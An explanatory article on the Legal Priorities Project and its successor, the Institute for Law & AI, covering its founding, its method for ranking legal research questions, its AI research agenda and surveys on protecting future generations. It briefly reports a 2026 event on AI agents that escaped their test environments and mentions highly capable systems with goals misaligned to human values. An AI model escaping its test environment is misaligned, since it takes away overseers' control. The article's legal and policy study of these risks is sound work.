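# The Legal Priorities Project and Legal Scholarship on Existential Risk and AI

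## What was the Legal Priorities Project, and what has it become?

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) was a research organisation founded to identify and answer the legal questions that matter most for humanity's future. Four researchers who had met at Harvard Law School launched it publicly in August 2020. Its first concern was protecting future generations. The organisation has since narrowed its work to artificial intelligence and renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Its lawyers now write scholarship on AI, advise legislators and regulators, and run fellowships for other lawyers.

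### The vocabulary

Much of LPP's early vocabulary came from outside the law, including from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort or money does the most good. A follower might compare charities by how many deaths each prevents per dollar and give to the best one, even if it works on another continent.

Many people in that movement also hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If a government were choosing where to bury nuclear waste, for example, a longtermist would give real weight to the people who might dig there in ten thousand years, and would add that future people could far outnumber those alive today.

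An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, such as an engineered virus that could kill everyone. Global catastrophic risks are a wider class that covers very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. This class would also include a virus that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild.

Legal longtermism is the view that law and legal institutions should protect the far future. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter, LPP's director, counted 81 constitutions then in force that already protected future generations. Their drafters may not have been longtermists. Winter thought the strongest protection in practice came from clauses that grew out of environmental rights, and gave Germany and Brazil as likely examples.

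### How legal scholarship is made and used

Much legal scholarship is doctrinal, meaning that it works out what existing statutes, cases and treaties require. Doctrinal scholars take an unsettled question, collect the relevant legal materials, and argue for the reading that fits them best. This is often the right first step with a new technology. Winter complained in the same interview that people debate new rules before checking the old ones, even though a country with no statute on self-driving cars, for example, still has product-safety law that applies to them. LPP's doctrinal work included a paper by José Villalobos, Matthijs Maas and Winter, in progress in early 2023, which argued that states already have a duty under international law to mitigate existential risk.

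In the United States, such articles usually appear in law reviews, which are journals edited by law students. The students choose the articles and check the footnotes, often without the review by outside specialists that most academic fields expect. Authors can send one manuscript to many law reviews at once and use an offer from one to press a more prestigious one for a quick answer. According to the Legal Priorities Project's annual report for 2022, several general-interest US law reviews had accepted a survey of legal academics by Winter and his co-founder Eric Martínez, while others were still considering it.

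Acceptance by a law review is therefore weaker evidence that specialists found an argument sound than acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal. LPP used both routes. In 2022 it had seven peer-reviewed papers accepted, two as journal articles and five as book chapters. LawAI's article on law-following AI (AI agents designed to refuse actions that would be illegal if a human did them) appeared in the *Fordham Law Review*.

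Publication by either route is slow, so legal scholars circulate working papers first, mostly on SSRN, an online repository. LPP had its own series there, with 18 papers by the end of 2022. One of the earliest was the research agenda that Winter, Schuett and colleagues released in January 2021. *The Legal Priorities Project*, a post on the legal research blog beSpacific, reproduced the agenda's abstract and linked to the SSRN copy. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler wrote a working paper for LPP in 2021 on constitutional protection of future generations, and a shorter version that was easier to find later appeared on *Verfassungsblog*, a site for constitutional lawyers.

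Courts don't have to follow legal scholarship. An article reaches judges when a lawyer relies on it in argument, when a scholar who isn't a party to the case files a brief, or when a judge finds it useful in deciding a hard question. This can take a very long time. The standard success story, retold in the forum post *Legal scholarship*, is an 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis first set out a right to privacy. Opinions in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the Supreme Court case that ended state bans on contraception for married couples, still cited it in 1965. The example shows that scholarship can matter, but it is little guide to how ordinary articles fare, because people remember this one for being so unusual.

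Scholars can reach legislators more directly, and timing matters more. They draft model bills, comment on other people's drafts, testify, and brief the staff who write the text. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists all of these among the year's work. Public events are another way to reach legislators. On 24 August 2026, LawAI and an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS hosted a discussion of AI agents that had escaped their test environments, with Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, as keynote speaker (LawAI, 2026).

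LPP once leaned toward courts as its audience. In 2021 Winter suggested that judges might be a better audience than legislators, because future people cannot vote and other longtermist groups were already concentrating on legislatures, though he called this an open question. Most of the outside advice that LawAI now describes goes to legislatures and regulators.

### The founding

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came up in autumn 2018 in the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, according to the project's introductory post. The project had four founders. Christoph Winter, who led it, taught law at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and was also affiliated with Harvard, where by 2021 he was a visiting scholar in psychology. Eric Martínez was at MIT. Cullen O'Keefe, who got his law degree from Harvard in 2019, worked at OpenAI and was also affiliated with the Centre for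 the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. Jonas Schuett, who now goes by Jonas Freund, was at Goethe University Frankfurt.

The organisation has given several dates for its beginning, which refer to different events. The idea dates from autumn 2018. In its current description of itself, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI traces its roots to 2019, when Winter and Martínez met at Harvard Law School and started the project with help from O'Keefe and Freund. Winter likewise wrote of "early discussions in 2019" in the latest annual report. In the report for 2022, staff counted the project's grant applications from its "inception" in "late 2019", which is probably when there was first an organisation to raise money for.

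These dates mostly fit, but if Winter and Martínez met only in 2019, they did not yet know each other when the idea arose. Perhaps one founder had it first, other members of the student group did, or someone misremembers the date by a few months. LawAI's current account of its origins does not mention effective altruism, whereas the launch post opened by announcing "a new EA organization".

That post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 30 August 2020, according to the forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry. By then the founders had raised two rounds of donations, registered a US nonprofit, held a seminar at Harvard Law School and organised a first summer research fellowship. They were also considering a centre at a leading law school.

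The founders' main aim was to establish "legal priorities research" as a field. Researchers would determine which problems legal scholars should work on (the "meta-level") and do the legal research those problems required (the "object-level"). The founders started with four areas: the governance of advanced AI, risks from synthetic biology, extreme risks from climate change, and the design of institutions and their decision-making.

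Idealist's *Legal Priorities Project*, an early profile on a site for nonprofit jobs, lists a broader set of activities, with foundational research first. LPP also planned to build a community of researchers and policymakers, support lawsuits that might reduce existential risk, and inform policy. "Establishing longtermism in law" was to be a key part of building that community.

The founders wanted LPP to grow slowly. One reader of the launch post suggested that LPP give work to law graduates whose start dates big firms had delayed because of the pandemic. LPP replied that it was limiting its search for collaborators because it first wanted a base of good work that would secure the field's reputation. In 2022, its core team was 6.1 full-time equivalents, including 3.6 researchers.

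### The institute at the end of 2026

LPP still used its old name in May 2023, when it published its report on 2022. It has since renamed itself LawAI and changed its focus and mission statement, having concluded that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time.

| Year and source | Stated mission | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020, Legal Priorities Project | Legal research on the world's most pressing problems, with a current focus on protecting future generations | AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change, institutional design |
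| 2022, Legal Priorities Project | Strategic legal research that mitigates existential risk and helps future generations flourish, and a field of people who share those priorities | Existential risks, increasingly AI and biological risks; general legal protection for future generations |
| 2026, LawAI | To promote security, welfare and the rule of law in the age of AI | AI |

AI was already first on the list in 2020, and the founders later dropped the other subjects. The larger change is in whom the work is for, since the mission statement no longer includes future generations or existential risk. The time horizon also looks shorter. In 2021 Winter described survey questions about people who will live more than a hundred years from now. In his message for the 2025 annual report, he wrote that the legal decisions of the coming years would plausibly shape humanity's path "for decades to come".

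LawAI's staff also describe their purpose in more practical terms than the founders did. They say their goal is to make actionable recommendations, not to be "interesting" or "erudite". Foundational research was once the organisation's primary aim, but it is now mainly the job of one of its three teams.

That team, Legal Frontiers, develops legal ideas for AI systems more capable than today's. Its main project so far is law-following AI; an earlier one, Chips for Peace, is a framework for international AI governance. The US Law and Policy team works closer to current debates, studying what powers regulators already have, how rules might use the amount of computing power that goes into an AI model, and how liability and insurance law would deal with harm from AI. The EU Law team concentrates on the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, and is publishing a legal commentary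 on them with the University of Cambridge. By LawAI's own assessment, its US team has played a "central" part in key policy debates and its EU team has had significant influence on how regulators apply the Act.

Winter is still the director. He is also an assistant professor of law and AI at Cambridge and, according to CSaP's *Dr Christoph Winter*, belongs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence there. O'Keefe left OpenAI for the institute. In November 2026, LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe* page listed him as managing director of research and head of Legal Frontiers. Mackenzie Arnold, who joined LPP in 2022, is managing director of US law and policy, and Emily Gillett was interim director of EU law as of June. The other two founders, Martínez and Freund, work at the University of Chicago Law School and GovAI respectively, but both sit on the board with Winter. The fourth member is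 Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford.

The institute has two main hubs, one in Washington, DC, near Congress, and one in Cambridge, England, near academic colleagues and within reach of officials in Britain and the EU. It is also setting up legal entities in the UK and the EU.

LawAI no longer shares its founders' caution about growth. Its staff rose from 20 to 28 during 2025, and it expected to grow by another 50% in 2026, which would bring it to 42. Net growth in the first half of 2026 seems to have been small. In late June, LawAI's *Team* page listed 29 people, excluding four visiting or non-resident professors, compared with 28 in the 2025 annual report when counted the same way. LawAI has continued hiring since then. Spencer Amdur, a former litigator at the American Civil Liberties Union and the US Department of Justice, was not on the June list but is now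 a senior research scholar, according to LawAI's *Spencer Amdur* page.

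## Why did its founders want to rank legal research questions?

Legal scholars mostly choose their own topics, for reasons such as a puzzling new judgment, a gap in a textbook, or a subject that law reviews want that year. LPP's founders thought scholars should also ask where their research would do the most good, and compare the answers. All four founders were among the ten authors of *Legal Priorities Research* (Winter, Schuett and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda that argued for this approach and applied it, listing projects for other legal scholars to take up.

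The agenda found at least some readers outside effective altruism. The US National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a briefing packet for a webinar, reprints the agenda's introduction and its chapters on AI and synthetic biology.

### The argument

The case for ranking research questions has four steps:

1. Scholars' time is scarce. Someone who spends two years on one question can't spend them on another.
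2. Legal questions differ greatly in importance.
3. Legal academics rarely compare questions on this basis.
4. So working out which questions matter most is valuable research in its own right.

Few people would dispute that time is scarce. The claim that some legal questions matter more than others rests on a view of the present. Earlier generations mostly left their successors better off, with more knowledge and stronger institutions, but some of that knowledge now makes it possible to kill everyone. The founders pointed to Covid-19. Scientists decoded the virus's genome within days and soon had a vaccine, yet most institutions failed to contain the spread. A deadlier virus, perhaps an engineered one, could do far worse. A legal question that bears even slightly on such an event may matter more than one whose answer would clarify a whole branch of contract law.

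There is less evidence that lawyers rarely make such comparisons, and the best figure concerns practising lawyers. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024), a study of LPP and allied groups, cites 2008 research by Deborah Rhode in which only 14% of public interest law organisations had "extensive" formal processes for making decisions. Academic law does have one large exercise that compares research, the UK's Research Excellence Framework. This government-sponsored assessment has existed in some form since the mid-1980s, according to *Legal research and the public good*, a 2023 article in the journal *Legal Studies*. But it grades research that universities have already produced, so it does little to help a scholar decide which of two papers to write.

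There is still little comparison of the kind the founders wanted. The Unjournal, a project that pays experts to evaluate research in public, has considered covering law. Its *Legal Scholarship Candidates* (2026) is an exploratory tool that uses AI to pick out legal papers with high potential impact. The forum users david_reinstein and The Unjournal (bot), in *Curating and evaluating high-impact legal research* (2026), wrote that the project had gone no further, mainly because it was still looking for an established legal scholar to help lead it. That fits the claim of neglect, though it might also mean that few established scholars want the role.

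### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

LPP compared problems using three criteria that are standard in effective altruism. Importance is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Neglectedness is how little work already goes into it, which matters because the first few researchers can usually get the easiest and most useful results. Tractability is how far extra work would go towards solving it.

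The Legal Priorities Project was already using this test in 2020. In the discussion under its launch post, it said that it was considering nuclear security but that the subject might be less neglected than others.

Suppose a scholar can study either who should pay when a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, or whether criminal law already punishes a company that recklessly risks a global catastrophe, even if the catastrophe never happens. The numbers in this table are invented.

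| Invented figures | Self-driving car | Reckless risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance: value of solving the whole problem | 100 | 1,000 |
| Scholars already working on it | 50 | 5 |
| Neglectedness: increase in effort from one more scholar | 2% | 20% |
| Tractability: share of the problem solved if effort doubled | 20% | 2% |
| Value of one more scholar | 100 × 2% × 20% = 0.4 | 1,000 × 20% × 2% = 4 |

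The calculation assumes that a small increase in effort brings a proportional share of the progress that doubling it would bring. On these numbers, one more scholar is worth ten times as much on the catastrophe question as on the self-driving car question, even though progress on the catastrophe question is ten times harder. But nobody has data that could show whether doubling the effort would solve 2% of the catastrophe problem or only 0.1%, and at 0.1% the value of one more scholar falls to 0.2, which is less than the value of one more on the self-driving car question.

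The effects of legal scholarship are hard to predict, which is a serious problem for ranking research questions. It's hard to see how anyone in 1890 could have forecast the long influence of Warren and Brandeis's article on privacy. Effective Thesis, an organisation that helps students choose research topics, cites another favourite example, Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide" in 1944 while studying patterns of state persecution. States later prohibited the crime under that name, which would have been similarly hard to forecast.

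Lemkin's case supports the founders' approach more than it seems to, though. Someone applying the three criteria could well have picked out mass killing by governments as a problem that deserved more lawyers, even if they could not have predicted how much influence one new word would have. Choosing a problem takes less foresight than predicting the fate of a particular paper.

The agenda conceded much of the point. It said that identifying the best projects involves high uncertainty about both facts and values, and that much of this uncertainty would remain even after applying its criteria. It therefore stated its assumptions openly and asked other scholars to criticise them. That's reasonable, but criticism corrects mistakes slowly in a field where results may take decades to appear.

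### Whose interests count?

How important a problem looks depends on whose interests count. Bliss, who observed LPP's meetings in 2021 and 2022, describes a method that starts from moral principles such as improving well-being or reducing suffering, then applies the three criteria. One advocate he interviewed wanted to treat everyone as equal, "not just in space, but also in time".

The agenda, which Schuett announced in the forum post *Legal Priorities Research* (jonasschuett, 2021), extends this concern to all sentient life and measures catastrophes partly in pleasure and pain. Alongside existential risks, it covers suffering risks, in which the suffering would vastly exceed all that has ever existed on Earth. It also defines "pleasure risks", or "p-risks", in which the world would miss out on pleasure on the same scale.

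Much of this is contested. Many philosophers deny that we harm people by failing to bring them into existence. On their view, extinction would be terrible for the people who died in it but would not harm the billions who might have lived afterwards. A scholar who agreed might cut the importance of the catastrophe question in the table from 1,000 to 50, and the self-driving car question would again rank higher.

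Winter said in his interview with Hear This Idea that ranking questions doesn't require longtermism. People with other values can rank them differently, so long as they are explicit about how and why. This defends the method but not the agenda's own list, which depends on longtermist values.

The advocates Bliss studied gave another answer, arguing that extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and that work to prevent it would often prevent smaller, likelier disasters too. This is a much better defence of research on engineered viruses or AI accidents, which someone who cares only about the living could support, than of research on the suffering of artificial minds that don't exist yet.

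### From problems to legal questions

LPP described its field as a branch of global priorities research, in which philosophers and economists study which problems humanity should work on first. Legal priorities research would draw mainly on law instead. Winter wanted to start from the biggest problems in the world and ask what law could do about them, rather than look for the biggest problems within law, which might include court backlogs or the cost of hiring a lawyer.

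The agenda's four main areas are AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research. Meta-research covers problems legal researchers face when setting priorities, such as whether to focus on national, international or comparative law. Space governance and animal law come in a shorter final part because the authors thought these needed more research before anyone could compare them with the other areas. They included animal law partly because very few people were working on it from a longtermist perspective, and very few longtermists were considering other species. They called this separation a mistake "in both directions".

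Unlike the list LPP announced in August 2020, this one includes meta-research as a separate area and omits extreme climate change, although the introduction still names runaway warming among the great risks.

Estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, whom the authors cite repeatedly, suggest one possible reason. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Many more lawyers were also already working on climate change. But Bliss warns that estimates like these could be off by several orders of magnitude in either direction, so the hundredfold gap between AI and climate change is weaker evidence than it looks. The list was never meant to be final, and the Legal Priorities Project published a further chapter in 2022.

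Some academics would object to any such list. *Legal research and the public good*, which isn't about LPP, argues that keeping law sound as a field of knowledge matters in itself, as well as for the public benefits that research can bring. Another objection is practical. If every scholar moved to the top-ranked questions, nobody would be left to maintain the ordinary law of negligence or jurisdiction, on which any lawsuit over an AI disaster would depend.

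The founders only invited interested scholars to borrow from their lists, and they had no power to make anyone do so. Their criteria also include neglectedness. A question becomes less neglected as more people take it up, so an up-to-date ranking would stop recommending it long before scholars had abandoned the rest of the discipline.

### The AI chapter

The chapter on AI shows how the method works in practice, and its subject later became the whole organisation's focus. In the National Academies reprint, the chapter opens by arguing for the subject's importance. It cites Ord's 10% estimate, another of between 1% and 10% for a serious catastrophe within a hundred years, and an unpublished survey of AI safety and governance researchers with similar results, but advises against putting much weight on the precise figures. It then divides existential risks from AI into accidents, misuse and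 structural risks.

An accident is any unintended and harmful behaviour by an AI system. The extreme case is a very capable system whose goals don't match human values. Engineers would have to find a way to prevent this, but the law could make companies use their solution, or slow development until companies met a safety standard. The chapter raises questions about how to do so:

- How should legislators define which systems a safety law covers, and who would monitor compliance?
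- Would strict European rules spread around the world, or would countries compete to have the weakest ones?
- How well would liability work as a deterrent?
- Do existing criminal laws already punish people for increasing the risk of an existential accident?

In his podcast interview, Winter gave an example about arson that helps explain the question about criminal law. If someone burns down a house with a stranger inside, a court may increase the sentence even if the stranger escapes unhurt, because the fire put a real person in danger. A court may also punish the arsonist for risking that someone was inside, even if the house turns out to be empty. Winter thought that developing transformative AI without making sure it wouldn't go horribly wrong might already fit this kind of offence.

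Even if engineers could give an AI system any values, somebody would have to choose them. The chapter discusses whose ethical views should count and how to combine them. Judges have some experience with a related problem, since they use principles such as proportionality to balance conflicting interests. The chapter also raises the question of how far the law itself could stand in for good values. This is close to the idea behind the institute's later work on law-following AI.

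Misuse means intentionally using AI to cause harm. The chapter's first scenario is a terrorist group or rogue state obtaining AI weapons. Governments might respond by restricting dangerous research, and the legal question is whether those restrictions would be constitutional.

In its other main scenario, an authoritarian government uses AI surveillance to suppress opposition permanently. The authors ask whether the law should ban certain surveillance techniques, and when stronger state surveillance could be justified to reduce other risks. These aims conflict, and the chapter doesn't settle which danger is worse. It also considers AI judges, who might apply today's legal values so rigidly that the law could no longer change with society.

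Structural risks come from how AI changes the world, even if no system malfunctions and nobody intends harm. For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI could find one side's hidden missiles, a first strike might look safe to the other. Competition is another structural risk, because companies or states that expect great power from winning a race may take fewer safety precautions. The legal tools under discussion include treaties, audits, certification and contracts in which developers promise to act responsibly.

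This part asks, surprisingly, when it would be better for governments not to know that someone is developing advanced AI. It gives no answer, but it clearly does not assume that more state control is always safer.

The chapter then turns to suffering risks, where its legal ideas are much less developed. In one scenario, a developer tells an AI system to create as many happy minds as possible, but the system gets the goal slightly wrong and creates vast numbers of depressed or anxious ones. In another, people make artificial minds suffer as a by-product of an experiment, a simulation of evolution or some other activity. This at least raises a recognisable legal question: when should the law protect an artificial mind, given that nobody is sure which of them can suffer? In a third, AI systems cause suffering deliberately, perhaps to carry out a threat. The chapter suggests wider extortion laws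 and treaties against such threats, but acknowledges that it is otherwise unclear what the law could do. By its own criteria, the subject scores high on importance and neglectedness and very low on tractability.

The section on sharing AI's benefits is closer to ordinary commercial law. If a few firms made enormous profits from AI, the way they first divided the money might be very hard to change later. One proposal, which O'Keefe had helped write, is a "windfall clause", a voluntary but binding promise by a company to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they reach an unprecedented level. The section also asks how competition law could restrain AI monopolies without removing the incentive to innovate, and which company structures would give safety enough weight. It notes that copyrights and patents expire but trade secrets can last indefinitely, so the public might never get cheap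 copies of a system that its owner kept secret.

The chapter is about ranking but does surprisingly little of it. It divides the projects by subject without saying which should come first, and it acknowledges that many are too broad for a single paper. For example, "How can the law reduce such race dynamics?" is a broad topic within which someone might find a research question.

### How neglected was the subject?

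According to the agenda, there was "surprisingly little" legal research on the long-term implications of AI. A footnote, also in the National Academies packet, lists eight notable exceptions. O'Keefe, who co-wrote the agenda, had written or co-written four of the eight, and Matthijs Maas, who later worked with LPP, had a part in three more.

The footnote is incomplete. The same chapter cites three more articles elsewhere: a 2013 article by Wilson in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal* on using international law to minimise existential and global catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, a 2016 article on whether international law has a role to play in the development of superintelligence, and a 2019 article on the United Nations' ability to manage existential risks, with a focus on AI. These bring the total to eleven, which is still a tiny literature for a problem that the chapter's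 authors ranked among the most important in the world.

A broader claim, that legal scholars had neglected catastrophes or future people in general, would be harder to defend. In *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), Edith Brown Weiss argued that each generation holds the planet in trust for later ones and owes them legal duties. The judge and scholar Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroid strikes, bioterrorism and other disasters in *Catastrophe* (2004). He also compared catastrophes with one another, though as problems for governments, not as topics for legal researchers. Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) dealt with how governments should respond to terrible but unlikely events. His *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) came out after the agenda, so the founders can't have overlooked it.

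Bliss points out that Posner and Sunstein are the two most cited scholars in American legal academia, but neither connected these books to the research on existential risk. So the founders were right that few legal scholars had studied the long-term risks of AI, but the wider subject had famous advocates long before LPP existed. If Posner's and Sunstein's books did not produce a field, perhaps the subject needed an organisation to recruit people to it, or perhaps most legal scholars had heard the case and weren't persuaded.

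In 2021 the founders couldn't tell which explanation was right. They wrote that it was unclear what legal researchers thought about the long-term implications of AI, and put a survey on their list of projects.

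## Do legal academics and the public want the law to protect future people?

The survey came soon after the agenda, and Martínez and Winter released the first results in August 2021 as a working paper, *Protecting Future Generations*. They then surveyed members of the public in the United States and later in ten countries. On average, both academics and the public wanted the law to do more for future people. But respondents could say so without giving anything up, and the American public was much less keen on letting future people sue.

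### The survey of legal academics

Martínez and Winter surveyed 516 legal academics at leading English-speaking and common-law universities. (In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, judges develop much of the law case by case.) Riley Harris, who summarised the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 88.6% of participants were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal. Most came from Europe, Oceania and the Americas, with 9.3% from Asia and 5.2% from Africa.

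In the two main questions, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and then how much it should. "Welfare" covered rights, interests and well-being. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) reproduces both questions. Winter said in his interview with Hear This Idea that the researchers grouped people by when they live, into those alive now, those living in the next 25 years, those living 25 to 100 years from now, and those living later still.

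Respondents thought the law gives people more than a century in the future about a third of the protection it should. Their ideal level for these people was roughly the level they thought living people already have. They still wanted more protection for living people than for anyone in the future, and more than living people get today. They also wanted the law to do more for animals and foreigners, but the gap between actual and ideal protection was widest for people in the far future.

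Martínez and Winter also asked whether existing doctrine offers a reasonable legal basis, at least in some cases, for granting standing, the right to bring a claim before a court. According to a post on the study republished by the Environmental Law Institute, 68% of respondents thought it did for people living up to 100 years from now and 51% for people living later. The figures were 99% for people within the jurisdiction, 90% for people outside it, 74% for the environment and 59% for animals.

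This standard is easy to meet, because a lawyer can think an argument is reasonable and still expect it to lose, and "some cases" might mean one very unusual case.

Commentators even disagree about whether any court has already granted future people standing. Harris writes that none has, while the Environmental Law Institute's post lists a handful that have, including those in *Minors Oposa* in the Philippines in the 1990s and a Pakistani case from 2016. Living children brought both cases, so the answer probably depends on whether a child who sues partly on behalf of the unborn has won standing for them or only for herself.

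### What respondents thought the law could do

Martínez and Winter asked whether there are feasible, predictable legal mechanisms for influencing the future, since laws meant to protect future people are of little use if nobody can predict their effects. Of the respondents, 74.5% agreed that such mechanisms exist for influencing the future at least 100 years from now. For 1,000 years, 40.9% agreed, which was still more than the share who disagreed. About 73% also agreed at least somewhat that legal methods are among the most predictable and feasible ways of helping people more than a century from now.

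They then put the question about mechanisms again for particular areas of law. "Agreed" in this table includes people who agreed only somewhat.

| Area | Agreed for 100+ years | Agreed for 1,000+ years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law as a whole | 74.5% | 40.9% |
| Environmental law | 86% | 55% |
| Constitutional law | 82% | 43% |
| Property law | 78% | 44% |
| International law | 77% | 47% |
| Tort law (liability for harm) | 73% | 33% |
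| Administrative law | 72% | 37% |
| Contract law | 64% | 33% |
| Criminal law | 63% | 32% |

These answers are inconsistent. Environmental law is part of the law, so anyone who thinks it can predictably influence the next century must think the law can too. Yet environmental law scored about 12 points higher than law as a whole on the shorter horizon and 14 on the longer one. Constitutional, property and international law also scored higher than law as a whole on both horizons.

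Winter called this one of the funniest results. He and Martínez suspected the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general one that includes it. People may find it easier to picture a law that protects a forest for a century than "a legal mechanism" that does some unspecified good. Harris suggests that the general question made experts underestimate the law. Either explanation could be right, but the change of wording raised agreement by more than ten points when it should not have raised it at all. That is a reason to treat 74.5% as "a clear majority" and not to rely on the exact figure.

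Respondents were least confident about AI, the subject LPP later chose. Asked about mechanisms for particular problems, 84% agreed for climate change, 78% for animal welfare, 74% each for space governance and global poverty, 66% for nuclear war, 65% for biological risks and 56% for AI. Winter attributed this to people knowing much more about how to limit climate change than about how to make advanced AI share human values. That seems plausible. The figure is also old, since the working paper appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, when few law professors had reason to think about AI law.

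### What the American public thought

The first study of the public was mainly about AI. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) studied whether Americans would give legal protection to an AI system that could feel pleasure and pain. For comparison, they asked about eight other groups, including two groups of future people.

They recruited 1,069 US adults through Prolific, an online platform that supplies survey participants, using its representative-sample option. Eight people failed an attention check, a simple multiplication problem, which left 1,061. The participants rated actual and ideal protection from 0 to 100, as the academics had. They then said whether each group should have the right to bring a lawsuit "in at least some possible cases". The last column includes everyone who accepted or leaned towards this.

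| Group | Protection now | Ideal protection | Ideal ÷ now | Should be able to sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in the jurisdiction | 61.9 | 93.7 | 1.5 | 90.6% |
| People outside it | 38.6 | 67.8 | 1.8 | 71.3% |
| People not yet born, up to 100 years from now | 34.4 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 43.8% |
| People more than 100 years from now | 24.9 | 63.0 | 2.5 | 41.4% |
| Animals | 40.8 | 73.0 | 1.8 | 47.7% |
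| The environment | 40.4 | 84.8 | 2.1 | 60.5% |
| Unions | 50.2 | 67.7 | 1.4 | 82.2% |
| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 | 0.6 | 66.7% |
| Sentient AI | 23.8 | 50.0 | 2.1 | 34.9% |

The public's views were close to the academics'. Participants wanted the law to protect people in the far future about two and a half times as much as they thought it does now. That ideal level of protection was again about what they thought living people already have.

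In their Verfassungsblog post, Martínez and Winter used both surveys to argue that legal longtermism is common sense, and even a "democratic mandate". The table gives some reasons to doubt this.

The participants wanted more protection for eight of the nine groups. They could raise one group's rating without lowering another's, so we can't tell from these ratings what people would choose if the groups' interests conflicted. People in the far future rank seventh in ideal protection, below animals and slightly below unions.

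The post also claims that the gap between actual and ideal protection was larger for people in the far future than for any other group. In the public survey, the ratio between the two was largest for people in the far future, but the difference was about 38 points, compared with 44 for the environment.

Fewer than half of the participants thought future people should ever be able to sue. More would let corporations sue, even though corporations were the group they most wanted to see less protected. So a high protection rating is a poor guide to which rights people would grant. Martínez and Winter reported the lawsuit figures in full in the original paper but left them out of the post that called legal longtermism common sense.

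Support for future people was higher on another question. About 64% of participants thought that at least some people in the near future count as "persons" whom the law should protect, and 62% thought so for the far future. Perhaps participants readily saw future humans as persons but struggled to imagine how someone who doesn't exist yet could take legal action.

### The studies in other countries

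*Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), a chapter that LPP had listed as Martínez and Winter's work, extended the research to 2,938 members of the public in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sample averaged about 294 people per country and reached well beyond the English-speaking world, but it did not include India, China or any country in the Middle East.

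According to the abstract, participants widely endorsed increasing legal protection for future people and extending personhood and standing to at least some of them. The support for standing is surprising given the American survey. Respondents in other countries may be more willing to let future people sue, or the questions may have differed.

In some scenarios about national and international lawmaking, participants also put the interests of future people ahead of those of people alive today. This is better evidence of their priorities than a rating scale that lets them give every group 100, though they were still choosing for an imaginary legislature.

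It also seems to conflict with other psychological research. In Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), an online discussion with contributors to a book on longtermism, the researcher Stefan Schubert wrote that most people prioritise those alive now over future people, and that psychologists know this well. Both findings can be true if people usually put the living first but make exceptions when the stakes for the future are high enough, which is consistent with the word "some" in the abstract.

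The same book contains an overview of the whole research programme. In the working-paper version, *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, Martínez and Winter (2023) brought together several of these studies and concluded that experts and the public widely endorse the abstract principles of legal longtermism, whatever their gender, culture or politics. Since the overview draws on existing studies, it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of them.

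The claim about politics is also weaker for academics than for the public, because 80.4% of the 516 academics were at least somewhat liberal and no more than about a hundred were centrists or conservatives.

### Can opinions change the law?

These studies belong to experimental jurisprudence, which uses data, usually from experiments, to answer questions in legal philosophy. Legal philosophers often appeal to intuitions that "we all" supposedly share, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* explains, and a survey can check whether people do share them.

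Martínez and Winter noted in their 2021 paper that whether a court or legislature should care about the answer depends partly on how democratic one thinks law should be. If law ought to reflect what ordinary people think, evidence of their views is relevant. On a more technocratic view, which leaves such questions to experts, public opinion about legal standing matters little.

A separate argument for listening to experts is that a considered consensus among law professors is some evidence about what the law is (Martínez and Tobia 2023, *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?*). Martínez and Tobia add that, on theories that ground law in the practice of legal officials, the consensus might even help make the law what it is, if some professors count as officials. This argument could justify giving weight to the professors' answers on standing, which were about existing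 doctrine. It gives less support to relying on their protection ratings, which mostly concern what they would like the law to be.

Ordinary people's understanding affects court decisions more directly when a judge interprets a statute. If a statute doesn't define a word, American judges usually start from its ordinary meaning, roughly what a competent speaker would take it to mean in that context. The idea is that people should be able to know what a law requires of them, and that legislators voted for the words, not for anyone's private understanding of them.

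Suppose a statute required AI developers to report any "existential risk" from their systems, without defining the term. A developer finds that its model could help someone make a virus that would kill two billion people but leave the rest able to rebuild. A specialist would probably not call this existential, so the developer might not report it. An ordinary reader might well think two billion deaths were enough. People also use "existential" for much smaller harms, as when a newspaper calls a new competitor an existential threat to a company. A judge would have to decide which meaning applied, and the developer's liability would depend on that decision.

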